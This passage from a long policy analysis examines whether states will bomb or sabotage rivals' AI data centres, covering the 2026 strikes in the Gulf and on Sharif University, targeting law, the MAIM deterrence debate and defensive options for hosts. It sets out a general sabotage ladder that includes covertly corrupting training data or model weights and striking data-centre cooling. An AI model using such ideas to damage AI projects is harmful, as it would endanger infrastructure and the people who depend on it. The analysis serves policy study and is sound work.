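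Acquisition was not a serious alternative here either. American companies already had far better models, so a copy of Sharif's would have been nearly worthless to the attackers. The attackers could gain only by depriving Iran of the models, as with its uranium.

Satellite images that Al Jazeera obtained still showed the damage on 12 June. The university says it lost servers and research data built up over decades, so it evidently had not copied all of that data elsewhere. But no one died on the campus, where teaching had moved online, and the researchers can start again. Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, wrote that his country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs", which was true of what the staff knew, though apparently not of the data.

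The table sets the three main cases against Bostrom's claim.

| Case | Most likely aim | Could the attacker have acquired the project? | Was the attacker the stronger side? | The host's deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Economic pain; perhaps also cutting military support | No | Stronger than the hosts, far weaker than the United States | American protection, largely used up once the war began |
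| Stargate UAE (threat only) | To protect Iran's power plants by threatening an expensive American project | No | As above | The same, plus Iran's interest in a ceasefire |
| Sharif University | Probably to weaken Iran's military research; denying it AI is possible | It had no reason to | Yes | Missiles and drones that Iran was already firing |

### Did the American presence protect the UAE or endanger it?

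The UAE had done about as much as a small state can to tie itself to the United States. It hosted American troops, had given up Chinese technology in return for American chips, and had brought in several of America's largest companies. Iran still attacked the UAE on the first day of the war and went on to fire more than 2,800 drones and missiles at it, far more than at Israel.

On one reading, American forces and companies failed to protect the sites. They had not deterred Iran, and the air defences did not stop every drone. Data centres are large, easy to find and full of equipment that burns, so a few hits can do lasting harm. If defences stop 95 per cent of drones and an attacker sends 20 at one building, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf since before the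 war, called them "soft targets". In March he had described the strikes as "a harbinger of what's to come", according to Fortune (2026).

Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, argues that the sites were targeted because of their American connection. Iran's own statements support this, since the IRGC justified the strikes by citing the sites' supposed role in American operations and chose the companies on its list for the same reason. G42, one of only two non-American companies it threatened, had agreed to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei to get American chips.

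This reading has weaknesses too. The UAE lies within 200 miles of Iran, much closer than Israel, so it was an easier target regardless of its alliances. Iran also attacked oil facilities and hotels, and an attacker seeking economic damage might have hit a large data centre regardless of who owned it. All the Gulf data centres reported to have been hit belonged to American companies, but these companies run much of the region's cloud computing.

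The timing suggests that the American presence had different effects in peace and war. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and Iran is not known to have fired at either before 2026. Even after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar but not at the data centres. Fear of a larger war with the United States probably helped protect them. Once Iran was in that war, American ownership became a reason to attack the data centres.

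A host that relies on an ally for protection therefore takes on some of the risk of the ally's wars. The Gulf states had not openly endorsed the attack on Iran and had privately signalled concern, according to Responsible Statecraft, but their data centres were still among the first places hit.

The UAE's government seems to think the alliance is worth the risk. It has kept its promises to invest in the United States, and in July the Trump administration let G42 and American companies operating in the UAE obtain advanced chips without export licences.

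### When is a commercial data centre a lawful target?

The law on choosing targets is the same for both sides in a war, whoever started it. Just Security's contributors believe that the United States and Israel violated the UN Charter by attacking Iran, but they judge Iran's strikes by the same rules as any other state's.

Those rules divide all objects into military objectives and civilian objects. Nothing gets extra protection for being important to civilians. As Just Security points out in a separate article, calling a site "critical" or "essential" makes no legal difference to whether it is a target. A data centre becomes a military objective only if it meets both parts of a test:

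- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Storing military intelligence or running targeting software would count.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A speculative advantage is not enough.

A data centre is a lawful target only if that particular building contributes to military action, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data centre a lawful target. An attacker must also establish what the building does before striking it, and the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state media said the IRGC attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, which reverses the required order.

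A data centre may serve both banks and an army. Suppose one in twenty of its servers does military work. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a military objective, and the attacker need not count the loss of the other servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building, for instance if a hospital lost its records. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working for a day, does not count.

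On this basis, Just Security could not reach a final verdict on the AWS strikes, because nobody outside the companies and armed forces involved knows what the servers were doing. The attacks were unlawful if the servers had no military use and were not almost certain to gain one. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) agrees that the public record does not show that the strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes but concedes that there is too little information to be certain. SMEX argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets at all, though it wants operators and governments to take precautions so that they do not become lawful targets. Iran's Mehr News Agency, by contrast, argues that a data centre serving both military and economic purposes has lost its immunity as a civilian site.

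The same test applies to the strike on Sharif. If the data centre was running drone research for the IRGC, it may have been a military objective, but the attackers would still have had to weigh the harm to civilians. If it was training Persian-language models for businesses, it was a civilian building. The United States and Israel have not explained the attack, so outsiders have even less information about it than about the attacks on the AWS sites, for which Iran gave a reason.

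The test would make it hard to justify bombing a data centre just because a future AI system might be dangerous, even during a war. Planned military use counts, so a site training a model for the enemy's air force could be a lawful target. But Just Security notes that having trained a military model in the past is not enough, and a commercial model that might one day change the balance of power offers only a speculative advantage. The attacker's case is weaker still if the host has copies of the model elsewhere, because destroying one site then achieves less and it becomes easier to argue that the civilian harm is excessive.

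Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians by keeping military computing apart from civilian services where they can. South Korea has a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. The UAE is considering putting its most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Separation would give an attacker who cared about the law a reason to spare commercial sites, but it would offer less protection against the IRGC, which chose its targets by which companies owned them.

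## Does the argument hold between nuclear-armed rivals?

None of the countries whose data centres came under attack in 2026 has nuclear weapons. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which are both nuclear-armed, and Bostrom's sentence implies that such hosts run a lower risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that nuclear weapons will not protect a state that bids for AI dominance, because its rivals will sabotage the project anyway. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

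### The case for mutual sabotage

The argument begins with AI systems taking over AI research. Suppose a developer builds a system that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a human, then runs 10,000 copies. If those copies design their own successors without human help, Hendrycks and colleagues call the process an "intelligence recursion". Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of AI development in a year, and a rival that started a few months behind could end up years behind.

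They think this would threaten the rival's survival whether the project went well or badly. If it went badly, the developer could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. If it went well, the developer's government could use the AI to invent weapons that nobody else could match. Some, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly shut down a country's infrastructure, might leave other countries' nuclear forces intact. Others might cancel a nuclear deterrent by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down any missiles that survived a first strike.

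A frightened rival could respond in several ways, which they arrange as a ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or power plants. The authors think this step is probably unnecessary.
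5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The host could try to avoid the fourth step, a physical attack, by building underground, since nothing can currently protect a data centre on the surface from hypersonic missiles. But "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. A state that wants an AI monopoly must therefore assume that somebody will disable its project before it succeeds. The paper concludes that MAIM is already the default and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the danger.

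*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to make the standoff safer. Governments could spell out the steps by which they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The standoff would last only until states found ways to check each other's projects.

Under MAIM, the host has one of the strongest deterrents in the world, yet its rivals threaten it anyway because they fear the project more. The threat also comes much earlier than in Bostrom's account, where a state attacks a project it has failed to acquire. A state practising MAIM wants to keep its rival from ever attempting such a project. Theft does not replace sabotage under MAIM either. Replying to Wildeford and Delaney, a supporter of MAIM said that stealing weights is arguably itself an attack, because it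 narrows the gap between the two states.

### Has the threat restrained anyone so far?

If MAIM were already the default, there should be some sign of states holding back, but there is little public evidence of this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, the activity they say should provoke sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls.

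One answer is that no government thinks the critical moment is close. Mazarr writes in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If so, China has had no reason to carry out the threat, and the United States has had no reason to fear it. Covert sabotage may also have happened without becoming public. The record so far is therefore little evidence that MAIM works now, though it does not rule out MAIM working later.

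Some in Washington also support the idea, with China as the target. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, urged the US government to study its options if China were about to reach AGI first, including theft, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, along with their risks, including general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the proposal as widely criticised and notes that no attack had occurred.

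### One estimate of the chances

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | What it takes for granted | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | Nothing further | About 70 per cent |
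| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | The first claim | About 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | The first two claims | About 60 per cent |

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. He counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. The attacks he has in mind range from hacking to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country. He thinks the more severe attacks are much less likely.

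The 25 per cent is the chance that the whole sequence ends with the United States giving way. The first two steps matter more for Bostrom's claim, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. Delaney's figures therefore imply a 17 per cent chance that China seriously delays American AI and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome in which a great-power war would be most likely. The 42 per cent includes successful hacking campaigns, so it is not his estimate of the chance that China bombs a data centre. His definition also seems to leave out the case in which MAIM works perfectly and the threat alone stops the United States.

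These estimates are one author's judgements, and he says that others disagree with many of the details. The result would be 15 per cent if each estimate were ten points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

He gives the first claim only a 70 per cent probability, partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence. He finds the strategic case for an attack strong, but thinks Chinese leaders might struggle to act so far outside normal behaviour. On the third claim, American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might make a deal more attractive by slowing its own AI. American hawks could still reject any concession as weakness.

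Nuclear weapons affect this estimate in two ways. American weapons make an attack more dangerous for China, and China's own weapons give it less reason to fear an American superintelligence. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from an adversary with superintelligence, and Delaney thinks an attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A Chinese government that believed this could tolerate a large American lead in AI, but the danger would be greatest if a government no longer trusted its own arsenal.

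### Would a rival know when to attack?

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work on the subject.

| Condition | How MAIM measures up, in MIRI's view |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful: a model built for programming may also turn out to be good at AI research |
| The state making the threat can monitor the line | Poorly: even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do |
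| It can communicate the line clearly | Poorly: progress comes in small steps |
| It can carry out the threat | Only in part: sabotage delays a project without ending it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain: open attacks could escalate, though starting small might help show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful: a delay is a small price for world dominance |
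| The other state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: leaders usually dislike risk, but fear and domestic politics may override this |

The first three conditions concern the red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and that deterrence does not need a precise one anyway. As an example, Delaney notes that nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if intrusions always went unpunished.

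The comparison is limited because NATO can see the jet. A government can deter an act without saying exactly how it will respond, as long as both sides can tell when the act has happened. With AI, a rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

Automated research is also a late place to draw the line. MIRI thinks a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years before a recursion produces superintelligence. Even so, if a rival needed six weeks to notice a recursion and another six to decide what to do, a developer moving at ten times the usual speed would by then have made progress that ordinarily takes about 2.3 years.

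Inspections could give earlier warning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might examine a data centre and report only whether it was complying, so that no foreign expert saw any secrets. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand this. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can detect only through inspections. To get the inspectors in, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

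Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned that the two countries would watch each other with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a declared policy of attacking on uncertain evidence would add to the danger. It would also encourage haste and secrecy because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike.

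### Would a delay be enough?

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the result, because the host can rebuild and move its training elsewhere. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. The analyst had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development in any of these games, though he had seen only a limited number of them.

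To make a determined state give up, a rival would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then depend on punishment instead of denial, and MIRI expects this to carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the host would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would have less left for research. This point is sound. They also argue that if the host fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample proof of its hostile intentions. That inference is risky, because a host might fortify its data centres simply in response to a threat of attack.

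How much time China could gain by force depends on how many U.S. sites it could hit. By the earlier calculation, losing its five largest sites could set the United States back about 11 months, which would easily meet Delaney's six-month test. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit that many to stop AI development, but far fewer to delay it.

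### Would either side risk a nuclear war?

In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States suggested that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the review to argue that China could be risking nuclear war even if it only hacked an American project, and that Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings for the opposite purpose, as proof that a vague threat can deter. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. But the MAIM ladder includes cyberattacks on power plants that supply data centres, and if American warnings have protected the grid, they may also protect those data centres.

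A missile attack would be far more dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. An American president might have only minutes to decide whether missiles heading for Texas carried nuclear warheads. Saboteurs already inside the country would avoid that problem. Delaney mentions that China might secretly hire American criminals to cut cables or blow up buildings.

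Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop "ostensibly harmless activity". Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They cite Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, among others, in support.

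Nuclear-armed states do sometimes attack each other. In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting ended within days. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls it a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. But India was responding to the killing of tourists in Kashmir, which it blamed on Pakistan. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime could justify the attack only with a forecast of harm.

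Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But the Cuban case only partly supports MAIM, because President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and still chose a naval blockade over air strikes, and the crisis ended in a bargain.

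Russia may have a stronger motive than China. Delaney points out that it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models. Russia has no leading AI project that the United States could threaten to sabotage, so the United States would have to rely on its ordinary military and nuclear forces to deter it. Those forces give Russia a strong reason to choose sabotage over war.

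### Where the pressure goes instead

Nuclear weapons make an open attack between these states unlikely, so a government that badly wants to slow a rival's AI will probably start with covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build up their ability to hack AI projects so that they do not have to use missiles.

Secrecy makes sabotage safer but ineffective as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody identifies the saboteur, and that a host can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. The host can learn this without knowing which rival attacked it, but it must know that somebody did and why. If its engineers blame faulty chips, it won't realize it has been warned.

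Better security could also lead a rival to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM might not want American developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends strong security to keep model weights away from terrorists. A laboratory that Chinese spies can easily enter is probably open to other thieves too.

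A rival might also look for targets in third countries. China would run a smaller risk by attacking an American company's campus in the Gulf than one in Texas, but it would also achieve much less. Taiwan matters more because of its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan.

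Data centres in the Gulf became targets after war had already used up most of the hosts' ability to deter an attack. A war over Taiwan would differ in that both sides would presumably hold back their nuclear weapons at first, so each could still threaten nuclear retaliation if the other attacked its largest data centres.

Some scholars hope that the danger will lead to an agreement instead. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats of sabotage would help bring about such restraint, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating.

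Mazarr would instead begin with a formal commitment by each country not to attack the other's AI. He would back it with better intelligence and with data centres that are dispersed, concealed and harder to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both plans conflict with MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable.

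The choice between them depends largely on how fast AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever faces sudden defeat. If he is right, countries would give up little by promising not to attack, and the promise could last. In a fast takeoff, the promise would be hardest to keep when the lagging state had most to fear, and hardened data centres would make the leader harder to stop.

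MIRI favours setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could monitor these far more easily than a model's abilities, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Such an agreement might still depend on force. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries sign a moratorium and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. If the offender were China or the United States, the signatories would face the same risk of nuclear war as before.

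Relations between the United States and China leave limited room for agreement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, though Perry World House thinks agreements on nuclear uses of AI may be easier to reach than other kinds of arms control. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in September. But China's government has rejected calls to slow AI development, seeing them as an American attempt to secure dominance, according to an analyst quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. That suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace while also calling for the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". China is unlikely to sign an agreement that freezes the American lead. In Washington, the Speaker of the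 House, Mike Johnson, has said that rushing through even domestic AI regulation would mean losing the race to China.

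## What can a host without a strong deterrent do?

A host without a strong deterrent can still make an attack less worthwhile. In the worked example, the attacker could expect to avoid a loss of 15 by attacking the weak host, and to lose 5 by doing so. The table shows how far each kind of measure would have to shift that comparison if the host relied on it alone.

| Measure | What it changes for the attacker | Now | Attack stops paying |
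|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Share of the risk that an attack removes (q) | 50% | Below 17% |
| Borrowed deterrence | Expected damage from retaliation (d × R) | 2 | Above 12 |
| Reassurance | Loss if the project succeeds (L) | 100 | Below 33 |
| Agreement | Chance that the project succeeds (p) | 30% | Below 10% |

Few hosts could manage any of these changes, but smaller improvements add up. If the host cut q to 30 per cent and p to 20 per cent, and doubled the expected retaliation to 4, an attack would spare the attacker a loss of 6 but cause it a loss of 7. But some measures interfere with each other.

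### Air defence, burial and dispersal

A data centre's weakest parts are outside the building. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes Winter-Levy warning that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Spare chillers and generators are therefore a sensible first purchase, and rivals are unlikely to see them as a bid for dominance.

Stopping missiles and drones costs more. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reports that hardening, anti-drone systems and redundant power should add 15 to 20 per cent to the capital cost of new Gulf data centres. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* puts a gigawatt of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, so the extra cost would be $4.5 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt. Insurance may be harder to buy than these defences.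 In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), the head of the American power company Constellation asked who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could take out. A Shahed drone costs several times $5,000, but that is still a tiny fraction of the cost of the site.

Marks is more optimistic in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. He argues that Gulf air defences worked and that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries are, so what matters is whether governments protect data centres with the same defences. His point about missiles is fair, but drones did the damage at the AWS sites.

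Dispersal, which the UAE now plans, can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how well each site is defended. Suppose one hit disables a site. In the earlier example, where defences stop 95 per cent of 20 drones, a single campus has a 64 per cent chance of being hit. If the host splits it into five equal sites and the attacker sends four drones at each, the host loses 19 per cent of its computing on average. If q fell in proportion, it would drop from 50 per cent to about 14, enough to make the attack no longer worthwhile. But each site needs its own defences. If spreading the interceptors across five sites meant they stopped only 80 per cent of the drones, the host would lose 59 per cent of its computing on average.

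Estimates of the cost of burying a data center vary widely. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, estimates that building underground costs over $2,000 a square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, and takes more than three years. Abilene has roughly four million square feet of floor space, so burying a campus that size would add something like $4 billion to its $32 billion cost. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate several hundred billion dollars for the world's largest supercomputer, but they don't show how they calculated it.

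Their objection about expansion applies even if burial is cheaper than they think. A developer that later needed ten times as many chips could hardly fit them and their cooling into an existing cavern. If an ordinary site takes two years to build and a buried one takes six, the size of the largest site would grow 16-fold in the extra four years even if it only doubled each year, so a host that built underground would probably fall behind. Burial suits a smaller site that runs models the host has already trained.

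### How protection can hasten an attack

Building a bunker can give a rival government a reason to attack before it is finished, even if that government would otherwise have waited for better evidence. Suppose the bunker would cut q from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An attack before completion is worth 10 to the attacker, while an attack afterwards loses 2.

The bunker may also convince the rival that the host is making a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think rumours of hardening could be enough to do this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of an international ban on data centres in bunkers or aboard submarines, so that countries could trust each other not to run secret projects.

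Their worry has some basis. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could secretly train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only with great difficulty, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Mines with their own power supply would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still. A state that wanted to hide a project would therefore have better options than a known bunker, but a nervous rival might still worry that the host was hiding something inside.

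Protecting an AI project can also make it harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because a host will not want foreign inspectors near its military secrets. But a host that does this may lose the protection of air defences at sites such as air bases. It can partly avoid this conflict by using long-range defences that cover a whole district, and by installing them before anyone regards the project as dangerous.

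All of this matters most for a host near the frontier of AI development, because other countries won't see fortifying an ordinary data center, such as a bank's, as an attempt to gain global dominance.

### What an ally wants in return

A guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally could deter an attack even if the attacker thought the ally would probably not honour it, but the host has to give something in return. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips and, as The Straits Times reports, agreed to invest in American data centres. It lost its best alternative supplier and much of its bargaining power with the United States, and it did not get a mutual defence treaty.

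A host might get a firmer commitment from an ally by sharing the project with it. If the ally trained its own leading models there, an attack would hurt the ally directly, and the attacker would have more reason to expect the ally to retaliate. The host would have to let the ally's engineers in, and would probably lose the right to decide who else could use the models.

The ally could also end up with the whole project. Its engineers would know how everything worked and could take a copy of the weights home, and its government could then refuse to supply new chips. The project would have avoided destruction, but the ally would have acquired it. The host could ask to keep its own copy of every model, but the ally might well refuse.

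An ally's involvement in a site can also make it a target. The United States and Australia jointly run Pine Gap, an intelligence base in central Australia, which gives Washington a strong interest in Australia's security. But during the Cold War, Australian officials accepted that the Soviet Union would probably target the base in a nuclear war. In 2026, American ownership similarly became a reason for Iran to attack the Gulf data centres.

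Sharing a project with a leading AI power could also make rivals more afraid of it. If the feared loss rose from 100 to 200, the expected damage from retaliation would have to exceed 27 rather than 12 to deter an attack.

### Inspections and limits on training

Argentina and Brazil both had secret uranium enrichment programmes in the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, which still sends each country's inspectors to check the other's nuclear plants. Relations had already improved by then, so the inspections may have resulted from trust as much as they created it. Still, they show that two rivals can open sensitive sites to each other without an outside power forcing them to.

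A host does not have to remove a rival's fear completely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other states. They point out that a rival may doubt three things: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it for conquest. Suppose the rival puts each at 50 per cent. The chance of all three is then 12.5 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent threshold at which attacking the weak host becomes worthwhile. Lowering the last estimate to just under 40 per cent would bring the combined chance below that threshold.

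But a rival may learn little from today's promises about how the host would act once it was far stronger. Patell and Guest describe two versions of this problem. The gains from breaking a promise could grow until they outweighed any penalty, and a host that was sincere when it promised could change its mind or come under new leaders. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make conquest difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. Their more speculative ideas, such as putting assets in escrow and building AI systems that degrade automatically, depend on technology that does not exist yet.

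Limits on training are more practical because inspectors can count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a hidden group of 16 would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

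A secret site with 100,000 chips could break the limit in about seven hours, possibly before inspectors were let in, since the draft gives a country 24 hours to admit them to a suspected site. Breaking the limit would still be a long way from building superintelligence, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the limit. Inspectors could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours.

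A weak host would lose much of the project's value under the limits, and other countries might break the promises they made in return. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. A sensible host would ask for benefits that arrive early, such as chips or access to foreign models, and give up its own capabilities in stages.

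### Would a rival bomb a company it partly owned?

Bostrom (2025) has since proposed, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, giving foreign states a financial interest in the success of AI projects. One or more companies, most likely American, would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival governments could also buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others and might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

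He also suggests ways to make that promise harder to break. The company could put data centres and model weights in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the host cheated. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the data centres at home, which would run only while enough of those governments sent regular signed messages. If nine countries held keys and a site needed messages from four of them, it would take at least six countries acting together to shut it down.

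Bostrom hopes that investors in the project would have less reason to race against it or to resort to "desperate acts of sabotage". In the formula, owning shares raises the cost of an attack, because the attacker would destroy its own property. It also lowers the loss from the project's success, because the attacker would get part of the profits.

The first effect looks too small to restrain a state that fears for its security. A fifth of a trillion-dollar company is worth $200 billion, or about 1 per cent of China's annual output. A government willing to risk nuclear war to avoid subjugation is unlikely to be deterred by that sum. The profits might be much larger, but Patell and Guest note that sums which look huge today could seem trivial after AI had transformed the economy. A rival that had lost its independence might also be unable to collect the profits.

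Foreign owners are most likely to lose their property when relations collapse. After Russia invaded Ukraine again in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Chinese leaders presumably noticed that the same could happen to China's assets abroad. Bostrom thinks elites with personal investments might also lobby against hostile acts, but in 2022 the Chinese Communist Party reportedly barred the promotion of officials whose spouses or children held significant assets abroad.

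The keys would be more reassuring than the shares, because their holders could use them to stop the project. But in the nine-country version, China would need five other countries to join it in a shutdown, and most of the key-holders might be American allies. The United States would be unlikely to agree to let China stop the data centres alone. A shutdown would also achieve little if the company had copied its models to computers without the locks.

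Bostrom concedes that rivals might pursue their own projects even if they had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property. He replies that they would have stronger reasons to do so under a national project that shut them out entirely, which seems right. Foreign shareholding may reduce rivals' resentment at being excluded from the profits, but it does much less to reduce their fear of conquest.

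Foreign ownership might do more to protect a smaller host. An American president would find it harder to order an attack on an AI campus in the Gulf if American pension funds owned part of it, because voters who had never felt threatened by the project would lose money.

### A joint project or a treaty

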